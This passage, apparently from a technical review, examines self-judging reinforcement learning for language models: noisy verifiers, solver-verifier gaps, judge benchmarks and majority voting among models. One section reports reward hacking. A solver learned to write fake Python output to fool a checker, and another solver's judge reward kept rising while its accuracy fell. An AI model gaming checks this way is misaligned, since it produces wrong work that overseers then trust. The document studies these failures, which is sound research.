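In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of 16 attempts at a problem, choosing at random each time the problem came up. Reversing 5% to 20% of the groups gave average peak scores of 0.888 to 0.896. The peak was 0.880 at 30%, where J is 0.4, and fell to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. The score at 50% is still above the starting score even though J is zero, probably because the noise didn't affect the penalty for failing to format the answer as code.

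They also varied the two kinds of error separately. The grid shows the peak score for each combination:

| Right answers rejected | 5% of wrong accepted | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

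The score stayed at 0.851 or above whenever both error rates were 40% or less. But the grid can't show which kind of error is worse, because each error affected the whole group at once. If only one kind occurred, all 16 attempts got the same reward and GRPO learned nothing from them. Swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged. All the runs also used the same random seed, so small differences between cells mean little.

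Whole-group errors are also less harmful than most noise. They reverse the advantages without scrambling them, and the more numerous correct updates outweigh the reversed ones. Errors on individual attempts change which attempts win within the group. At a 10% error rate, the peak was 0.891 with whole-group reversals, 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues reversed attempts individually, and 0.854 when they reversed individual test results. A model that reads answers one by one seems more likely to make errors on individual attempts than on whole groups.

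They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the solver peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the solver peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each result comes from one run. The judges were also given the expected output of every test, which made judging much easier than it would be without an answer key.

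Plesner and colleagues are fairly cautious about the claim in their title. Their data, from only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, are compatible with a loss of nearly three points at 20% noise. Noise also harms some models much more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths benchmark after the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, against 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

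Random rewards, for which J is zero, can still raise accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and suggested causes include a side effect of GRPO's clipping rule and test problems that leaked into the model's earlier training. Other model families gained little or got worse. A rise in accuracy after self-judging, particularly in a Qwen model, is therefore weak evidence that the judge was any good.

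### When solver and judge are the same model

In the work above, the experimenter chooses the judge's error rates. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, instead model a loop in which a single model writes 16 answers to each question and grades them itself. The procedure discards the answers with low grades, then trains the model on the remaining answer with the highest probability per token.

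Sun and colleagues track two quantities. U_s is the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer, measured as the negative log of the probability it assigns to that answer. U_v is its uncertainty about the answer it selected. They treat low uncertainty as a sign of high ability. The gap between the two, G = U_s − U_v, drives both:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

The constants α and β set how fast the solver and judge improve, k sets how strongly the gap between them drives that improvement, and b allows some of the gap to remain at the end. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and the solver and judge both level off.

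If U_s starts at 10, U_v starts at 6, α is 2, β is 1 and b is 0, both end at 2. If the judge didn't improve (β = 0), the solver would stop at 6, where the judge began. In this model, a solver can surpass its starting judge only if the judge improves too, as the third premise of self-judging requires.

The equations don't establish that this happens, because U_v is also the loss that training minimises. Imitating the selected answers makes such answers more probable, so U_v tends to fall whether or not the model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

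The exponential curves fit the measured uncertainties well, with R² above 0.9 for Phi-4-mini, but they would fit many processes that level off about as well. Taken literally, the equations also have the odd consequence that a worse starting solver can finish ahead of a better one. If U_s had started at 12 instead of 10, with the same judge, both quantities would have ended at 0. The model seems more useful for describing training curves than for explaining them.

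Accuracy usually rose as uncertainty fell. Phi-4-mini's accuracy went from 30% to 45% on the MATH problems it trained on, and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But Phi-3.5-mini became more certain and less accurate after several rounds of training on MATH, perhaps because it was learning from wrong answers to which it assigned high probability.

Llama-3.2-3B failed in a different way on GSM8K. Selection helped at first, but the selected answers became less accurate as training went on, and after eight rounds they were worse than the model's ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that ranking by probability per token favoured long, repetitive answers. The equations don't allow for this decline because they assume that both abilities keep improving.

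Sun and colleagues also ran the loop on a one-billion-parameter model at three stages of development. The version already trained with reinforcement learning changed most slowly, with an α of 16, compared with 146 for the version without specialised maths training. This is only one small model, but it suggests that a heavily trained starting model may have less to gain from its own judgments.

### What self-rewarding converges to

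Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, try to prove that repeated rounds of training can overcome a poor start. They present this as explaining methods like Yuan and colleagues', in which the model writes a grade for each answer. But the proofs use a different reward, the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer, which doesn't involve asking the model for a verdict or giving it criteria to apply.

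Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model by κ₀, the average over questions of 1 ÷ (the probability of the model's most likely answer). A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 1% on every question has a κ₀ of 100. They prove that, for a single round with n samples, there are hard cases in which any algorithm fails on at least about √(κ₀/n) of the questions, ignoring some smaller factors. An algorithm fails on a question if the model still gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less.

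After T rounds, the share of questions on which that probability is no higher than 1 − δ is at most roughly

(1 ÷ (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that the most likely answer has on any question in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely one. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 samples and a c of 0.01, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that the influence of a poor start fades quickly.

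That conclusion is weaker than it looks because c, by definition, covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. Even after one round, the second term is therefore no larger than the first, and any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound. The starting model's least confident answer still affects c, however many rounds follow.

Training can also succeed by the theorem's standard when the likeliest answer is wrong. Suppose that on the earlier maths problem, whose answer is 12, the model gives 15 a probability of 40%, 12 a probability of 35% and 9 a probability of 25%. With the drift penalty at a weight of 1, each round of the idealised update squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Over three rounds, the probability of 15 rises to 46%, 58% and then 73%, while that of 12 falls to 25%.

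Sun et al. and Fu et al. both build on earlier work by Huang et al. on sharpening, in which self-improvement concentrates probability on answers the model already rates highly. A single attempt then gives what previously took many attempts and a selection step. Sun et al.'s results are consistent with this, since after training the model was more likely to produce a right answer within a few attempts but slightly less likely to produce one within a large number.

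Youden's J shows when sharpening helps. For a judge that accepts only the model's most likely answer, J is 1 when that answer is right. When that answer is 15, which is wrong, the judge accepts none of the right answers and about 62% of the wrong ones, so J is about −0.62. The judge therefore helps on some questions and harms on others, and accuracy ends up at the share of questions on which the most likely answer was right to begin with. That share can be well above the accuracy of a single attempt. To raise accuracy further, the judge needs information that the answer probabilities don't reflect, such as the fact that 15 doesn't satisfy the equation.

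### Errors that aren't random

Rad and colleagues' equation treats the judge's errors as unrelated to the content of the answer. But when a model judges its own answers, its errors as a judge may match its errors as a solver. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced some or all of an answer key with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the key and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of it. A correction designed for random errors didn't help, even when it used the true error rates.

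J can also vary from question to question, and an average can hide this. Suppose a judge accepts every answer to easy questions, which the solver gets right 90% of the time, and rejects every answer to hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the judge accepts 90% of all right answers and 10% of all wrong ones, so J is 0.8. But GRPO compares answers only within a question, and there the judge treats them all the same, so J is zero and the solver learns nothing. Real judges may show a similar pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

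The error rates also change during training, because the solver learns which answers the judge accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added specific faults to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the solver's accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero, because the solver learned to write imitation Python code with a made-up result. Another version accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything. Restricting this tolerance to answers on one side of the true value lowered the initial error rate, but training went worse. Measuring J before training would not have predicted these outcomes.

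Consistent errors don't always do visible damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model with ordinary unit tests that always accept certain wrong programs, and again with far more thorough tests. After 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. The model trained with the ordinary tests hadn't learned to produce more of the wrong programs they accept. But unlike a self-judge's verdicts, the tests stayed fixed and didn't depend on what the model had learned.

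A judge can also miss more wrong answers as the solver improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. With a 17% rejection rate, J is positive only if the judge accepts more than 83% of right answers. Rad and colleagues' equation allows J to change over time but doesn't predict how, and they leave for future work the case where the solver and judge change together.

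## How well instruction-tuned models judge before any further training

The first premise can be tested without any training. A model answers questions that have an answer key and judges its own answers, and researchers check its verdicts against the key. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with 21 models in *Mind the Gap*. Most of their experiments use base models and so give only indirect evidence about instruction-tuned ones, but their measure is close to what a self-judging loop needs.

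### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the rise in accuracy when a model's own judgments select among its answers:

gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

The earlier solver is right 40% of the time. If a judge accepts 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the judge keeps 28 right ones and 30 wrong ones. Accuracy among the kept answers is 28/58, or 48.3%, so the gap over the solver's 40% is 8.3 points.

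For yes-or-no verdicts on a single question, with p as the probability of a wrong answer, this works out as

gap = p(1 − p) · J ÷ (share of answers accepted)

The gap therefore has the same sign as Youden's J, and if the gap is positive on a question, training on those verdicts should help.

Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the share of wrong answers. In the example it is 8.3/60, or 13.8%. They prefer it because a strong solver leaves few errors to remove. But the same judge scores higher on this measure when the solver is stronger. With a solver that was right 80% of the time, the judge in the example would have a relative gap of 24%.

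### Differences by size and task

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model judge each one. In one method, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. They also ran knock-out tournaments between answers.

The table shows results for the Qwen-2 base models on school maths (GSM8K), small Sudoku puzzles and trivia (Natural Questions). The maths and Sudoku gaps come from written verdicts, and the trivia gaps come from word probabilities.

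| Model size | Maths accuracy | Maths gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | +0.2 | 0.7% | −0.1 | 6.5% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | +1.3 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4% | +2.4 | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | +0.8 |
| 72B | 81.7% | +2.5 | 8.8% | +17.0 | 41.5% | +0.3 |

On maths, the gaps are positive but small. The relative gap rises from 0.4% for the smallest model to 20.2% for the largest. Higher accuracy alone would produce a much smaller rise, so larger models do seem to be better judges. Song and colleagues report that, with suitable judging methods, the relative gap always grows with pretraining compute, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm. Their results include exceptions, such as the older Qwen-1.5 family, where the 7B model had a relative gap of 5.5% with written scores, against 6.9% for the 4B model.

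The judging method can matter as much as the model. When the 14B Qwen-1.5 model kept the 20% of its maths answers to which it gave the highest probability of "Correct", accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Filtering by its written verdicts instead raised accuracy by 1.8 points. When models wrote numerical scores, they gave their own answers a 10 more often than any other score. Song and colleagues used the answer key to choose the best cut-off for each scoring method, which a training loop without labels couldn't do, so some of their results are probably a little optimistic.

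Checking a filled Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated digits, yet most models couldn't do it usefully. Llama-3 70B solved 1.6% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts roughly halved their accuracy. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of maths checking in pretraining but little Sudoku checking. On trivia, no model's gap reached one point. A model that doesn't know who won an election has little basis for judging its own guess.

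### Is judging easier than solving?

There was little early evidence that instruction-tuned models could judge well without further training. In Pang and colleagues' 2023 sentence-writing test, only the largest of three models judged better than it would have by always giving the same answer.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, tested the claim on instruction-tuned models. Each model solved a problem, then separately chose between a right and a wrong answer to it, where random guessing would be correct half the time. The answers came with the benchmark, so the judge hadn't written them.

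| Model | Test | Solved | Judged correctly | Misjudged, among problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 66.0% | 66.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 52.7% | 62.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA | 32.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | MATH | 74.8% | 73.0% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 72.7% | 70.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GPQA | 46.1% | 56.3% | 37.3% |

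The last column shows the solve-to-judge gap. Across 12 models, including some trained specifically as judges, it averaged between 14% and 37%. The 7B model in the table had the largest gap. A 32B model trained to reason at length had a gap of 16%, so longer reasoning seems to help.

In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly, but as a judge it then preferred a wrong answer that halved the 4 to get the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4. It criticised the correct answer for using (8, 2). It seems to have followed the wrong answer's reasoning instead of working the problem out again.

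Sun, Yu and colleagues conclude that solving ability limits judging ability. Across models, better solvers do tend to be better judges, but the link is weaker within a single model. Their figures imply that the 7B model misjudged about 32% of the MATH problems it couldn't solve and 34% of those it could. Solving did help on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, where the model misjudged about 43% of the problems it couldn't solve and 34% of those it could. A good part of the gap between solving and judging ability may therefore just come from weak judging in general.

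Putting the correct answer in the judge's prompt raised the 32B model's average accuracy from 66.7% to 94.5%, but the 7B model's only from 60.0% to 82.6%. Even when given the answer, the 7B model often failed to pick the response that matched it.

These tests give little support to the idea that judging is easier than solving. The 7B model got about two-thirds of the MATH problems right in either role, even though guessing would score 50% for a judge and almost zero for a solver. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, its judgments were no better than chance.

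### Checking facts and recalling them

Judging whether a fact is correct seems easier for models than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models became able to confirm a fact earlier than they could recall it. When training moved on to unrelated material, recall collapsed quickly while checking declined more slowly.

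A similar pattern appears in much larger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score instead, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, which gives a J of 0.68.

This seems to contradict the near-zero trivia gaps in *Mind the Gap* because the two studies measure different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model usually finds its own wrong answers plausible, and plausible errors are harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues' test on the Billboard song chart supports this explanation. They asked models whether a song held a certain position in a given week. Models rejected false pairings less often when the song had held that position a few weeks earlier or later than when it was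 a random song from the top ten.

Their experiments with updated facts show a more extreme version. After training on a new answer to an old question, models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers when judging.

Smaller models may also be especially weak at rejecting false statements. In the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families, the smaller versions lost more of this ability than of the ability to accept true statements. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve overall checking. It made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements.

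### Base and instruction-tuned starting points

Few experiments compare how well a base model and its instruction-tuned version judge solutions. Song and colleagues' Sudoku test includes two such pairs. The 72B Qwen-2 base model solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17.0 points, while the tuned version solved 8.2% and had a gap of 23.0. Tuning seems to have improved the model's judging but not its solving. At 7B, tuning made almost no difference, and neither version had a useful gap.

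In Song and colleagues' maths results for tuned models, the relative gap no longer rose steadily with size in the Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5 families. It did in Llama-2, but with only three models. The researchers suggest that tuning adds complications, and that some developers had already used a form of self-improvement to produce the tuned model, which would leave a smaller gap to find.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each model judged its own expressions, and those verdicts were the reward. The instruction-tuned model started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base model ever reached, and rose to more than 80%. It improved with either of two judging prompts, while the base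 model improved only with the longer prompt, which instructed it to check the expression without looking for a new one. This directly supports starting with an instruction-tuned model, although the evidence comes from one small model on a task where checking takes a single line of arithmetic.

In *No Free Lunch*, the best-known contrary evidence, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for confidence, using measures such as how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. They report that this helps base models at first but gives instruction-tuned models little or no benefit. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version with one of these rewards.

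| Training steps | Base, MATH500 | Tuned, MATH500 | Base, GSM8K | Tuned, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 77.8% | 82.1% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% | 74.5% |

The base model's gain on MATH500 came mostly from learning to follow the answer format. Before training, it put 67 answers in the wrong format, and 31 of those were otherwise right. After 20 steps, only three answers were in the wrong format, while the number of right answers, ignoring format, fell from 291 to 289. Before training, the tuned model scored higher on both tests than the base model did at its best, probably in part because it already followed the format.

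Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's predictions are. Tuned models start with less entropy, so rewarding confidence has less of it to reduce. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its tuned version in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% of the tuned model improved substantially, but a blend with 20% barely improved.

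Zhang and colleagues may have mislabeled two of the models in this comparison. They list Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but those are the names of the tuned versions, and the base versions' names end in "-Base". The 4B model also scored 50% on the 2025 AIME before any further training, which would be remarkable for a base model of that size. If these were the tuned versions, two tuned models did improve. Qwen3-1.7B went from 58.7% to 74.8% on MATH500 with one of the rewards, perhaps largely because it stopped reaching the length limit before answering.

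These rewards depend on the model's confidence and don't require it to judge whether an answer is right, so the results are little evidence of whether tuned models judge better than chance. They suggest, though, that tuned models have less to gain from becoming more confident in the answers they already favor. A training loop that starts from a tuned model therefore depends more on verdicts that provide information beyond the model's confidence.

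Instruction-tuned models can still improve with other label-free rewards. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, trained models, including instruction-tuned ones, by rewarding responses to which a separate model assigned high probability. The trained models beat the original models in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. This is weak support for self-judging, because a separate model can supply information that the solver lacks, and because a language model judged the comparisons.

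### Scores on judge benchmarks

Judge benchmarks usually present two responses, one known to be better, and measure how often the judge picks the better one, so random guessing would score about 50%. Sun, Yu and colleagues report scores for two small open models before any training as judges, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 7B Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Benchmark | What makes a response better | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
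|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mixed: chat, safety, reasoning | 79.1% | 75.1% |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 71.4% | 63.0% |
| PPE Preference | Votes by human users | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| PPE Correctness | A right answer | 56.7% | 61.0% |

All eight scores are above chance, so the first premise holds in this loose sense. But the scores are lowest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correctness, and the training loops in the previous sections depend most on judging correctness. PPE Correctness has five parts, and the model averaged 60.0% on the three in the earlier table. If the parts count equally, it scored only about 52% on the other two, which cover coding and following precise instructions. Qwen3-8B, the strongest starting model in CoNL, is newer than both models tested here and may well judge better.

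A self-judging loop depends on the model being able to tell its own correct answers from its incorrect ones, on questions it gets right only some of the time. Even a high score therefore wouldn't settle whether the loop will work.

A model with a good benchmark average can still judge hard questions poorly. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97.5% on ordinary chat and 58.3% on hard chat. If the training questions resembled the hard chat, its verdicts would be little better than guesses.

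How well a model judges also depends on where the answers come from. Most benchmark pairs contain other models' mistakes, and the trivia results suggest that a model can completely lose the advantage of judging when the mistakes are its own.

A more relevant test would sample perhaps 16 answers to each of a few hundred questions with known answers, and keep only the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each of those questions, it would measure how often the judge accepts the right answers and how often it accepts the wrong ones.

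The result would also go out of date during training. Song and colleagues had models of different sizes judge each other's answers within the Qwen-2 and Llama-2 families. The gap was larger when a stronger model judged the same solver, and smaller when the same judge assessed a stronger solver, whose errors were harder to spot.

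## When agreement among models tracks quality

The second premise of self-judging is that an answer several judges prefer is usually the better one. Models can agree as solvers or as judges. Solvers agree when they separately reach the same final answer, which anyone can check by counting matching answers. Judges agree when they give the same verdict on answers they have read. Majority-answer training uses agreement between solvers, while CoNL mostly uses agreement between judges.

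Voting tolerates fewer errors among judges than among solvers, because wrong verdicts often have to match, while wrong answers can differ. Four solvers that fail a maths problem may produce four different numbers, each with only one vote. Four judges that are wrong about whether A is better than B all give the same verdict.

### The arithmetic of a jury

Suppose five judges each give a yes-or-no verdict, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

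10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority of five is right 41% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further.

Shared errors weaken the effect. Suppose that on half the questions all five judges share a source of error, such as the same misreading, so they are all right or all wrong. On those questions the majority is no more accurate than one judge, so its overall accuracy drops from 68% to about 64%. Adding more judges could not raise it above 80%.

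Judges can also share errors just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose five judges are each right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones, and half the questions are easy. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right 99% of the time on the easy questions but only 16% on the hard ones, or 58% overall, which is slightly worse than a single judge even though the judges never influenced each other. Voting improves accuracy only on questions that each judge is more likely to get right than wrong.

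When answers are open-ended, voting can work well even if each solver is right less than half the time. If five solvers are each right 45% of the time and their wrong answers never coincide, the right answer wins whenever at least two of them reach it, which happens 74% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among five solvers with the same accuracy is right 41% of the time.

### How often models fail together

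*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measures the correlation between models' failures on the same questions, which is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. It compares repeated samples from one model, three Qwen models of different sizes, and models from different companies, keeping the panel size fixed.

| Panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean |
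|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, resampled | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Same family | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Different families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Failures are most correlated among samples from one model on all five benchmarks. It is less certain that a panel of models from different families is better than a panel from one family, because the same-family panel had the lower correlation on three of the five.

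To see what such correlations would do to a jury, one can use Liu's statistical model. In it, each question has its own probability p that a model gets it right. These probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose mean is the average accuracy and whose spread produces the measured correlation. For judges that are right 60% of the time and give yes-or-no verdicts, the model implies:

| Error correlation | Majority of five is right | Four judges unanimously wrong | Four judges right, when unanimous |
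|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 3% | 84% |
| 0.47 | 61% | 18% | 67% |
| 0.68 | 60% | 26% | 63% |

If judges' errors are as correlated as Liu found for a single model, a vote is barely more reliable than one judge's verdict, and even a unanimous vote is hardly more trustworthy. Judges from different model families do only slightly better. These figures are a rough guide because Liu measured errors in solving problems, and errors in judging may be more or less correlated.

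Liu's panels nevertheless did well, because their members solved the problems instead of giving verdicts and their wrong answers scattered. In Liu's model, the share of questions on which all M models give the same wrong answer is

s^M · (average of (1 − p)^M)

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. If s is one half, four models agree on a wrong answer one-sixteenth as often as they all fail. For a yes-or-no verdict s is 1, so this protection disappears.

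On MATH-500, four models from different families all agreed on the answer to 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, all four agreed on only 13% of the questions and were right on 77% of those. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options, they all agreed on 48% of the questions and were right on 70% of those.

Liu read the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed on an answer that the grading program marked wrong. Two of these answers were right, but the program had not recognised their format. Two others show that the models had learned the same conventions despite being trained independently. In one, every model gave an enthalpy of formation of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. In the other, they all made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

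The science scores look too low. The panel scored 36.9% on GPQA and 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, while Sun, Yu and colleagues measured 46.1% and 72.7% for an older, much smaller Qwen model. Faulty grading may explain part of the difference. It would also make the models' errors look more alike than they are, since the same fault would affect all of them.

### Answers from peers and scores from one judge

Liu also tested three ways of choosing among 12 answers that Qwen3-235B had written to each question. In the first, the model scored its own answers from 0 to 10. The second took the majority answer, and the third chose the answer that most of the models from other companies had reached independently. The bottom row gives the accuracy of a perfect selector.

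| Selection method | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores its own answers | 30.0% | 62.2% | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Majority of its own answers | 36.7% | 65.4% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Agreement with other models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 56.7% | 79.1% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

Choosing answers by the model's own scores worked less well than choosing its most common answer, which is some evidence against self-judging. Liu used only one scoring prompt and scored each answer only once, so comparing answers in pairs or scoring each one several times might have worked better.

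Agreement with other models did best on all four tests, but this may be because the other models were stronger. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the panel's members, scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 by majority vote over its own answers, compared with Qwen's 36.7%. To separate diversity from strength, Liu compared panels whose members had the same average accuracy. Distinct models beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, but the difference was only −0.8 to +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

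A majority vote among weak models can also be less accurate than the best of them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, took a majority vote among three small models before training them. On school arithmetic, the majority was right on 72.9% of the problems and the best single model on 85.8%. On problems from MATH-500 with whole-number answers, the figures were 25.8% and 32.6%. Someone without an answer key wouldn't know which of the three was best, so a vote may still be a reasonable choice.

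### Ranking models is easier than ranking answers

Some of the most impressive evidence for agreement concerns the ranking of whole models. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, asked 15 models to answer 448 GPQA questions. When two models chose different options, another model picked between them without seeing the answer key. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each judge i trusts each model j, written T_ij, and gave every model a score t that satisfies

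t_j = sum over all judges i of t_i · T_ij

A judge's opinion therefore counts for more if the group rates that judge highly. The equation has only one solution once the scores add up to 1, which resolves the apparent circularity. This weighting works best if models that answer well also judge well.

The resulting order had a Kendall correlation of about 0.77 with an online leaderboard of GPQA scores, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The method put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as the leaderboard. A random ranking would do that well about once in 200,000 tries.

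Single verdicts can be much less reliable than the rankings built from them. If two models disagree on 200 questions and the judges' verdicts favour the stronger one just 55% of the time, counting all 200 verdicts will still put the stronger model ahead about nine times in ten. In training, however, every verdict changes the solver, and the mistakes are not averaged out in a final ranking.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) measured how closely judges agree about models and about individual texts. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, used the same checklists to score texts that 32 models had written for 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.99. When they scored one model's texts on different tasks, the correlation was only 0.72. A stricter measure, which also treats one judge's consistently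 higher scores as disagreement, gave 0.67.

Agreement during training may be lower than even 0.72, because that figure comes from comparing texts written for different tasks, some harder than others. GRPO compares several answers by the same model to the same task, and the differences between those are probably smaller and harder to agree on.

The judges also agreed less about better models. The researchers suggest this may be because flaws in good writing are subtler, but the cause could also be statistical. If a strong model's texts are all similar in quality, small differences between judges will lower the correlation more than they would if quality varied widely.

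Agreement also depended heavily on the checklist. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the average correlation was about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when the judges had to use the same five headings, such as style and structure, even though each still wrote its own criteria under them. Song, Zheng and Xu conclude that much of the agreement between judges comes from the shared checklist. This doesn't make the agreement spurious. If one person marks an essay for spelling and another marks it for argument, they will disagree more than two people who both mark the argument, though all of them may be marking well.

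In one example, two judges agreed because both missed the same problem. They praised an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China and gave it 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10, but neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in 2021. When the researchers made the judges recall relevant knowledge before scoring, the first judge lowered its score to 6.5, while the other again gave 9.9.

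Across the two models the researchers studied in detail, recalling knowledge and writing criteria in this way lowered agreement by 21% to 34%. They take this as evidence that the original consensus was shallow. But they had no human ratings, so they can't tell whether the new scores were more accurate or just less consistent.

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) rewards a rubric for helping a small frozen judge tell a preferred response from a worse one, instead of using agreement to measure the rubric's quality. The preferred response is often just the one written by a later version of the solver.

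### Training on answers that peers share

Unlike in the evidence so far, Liu also trained a model on the agreement, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the solver. The solver wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems, and Liu trained it to imitate up to two of the solutions whose answer matched a target. The target was the solver's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the correct answer. A second experiment used a larger solver, the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

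| Target | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
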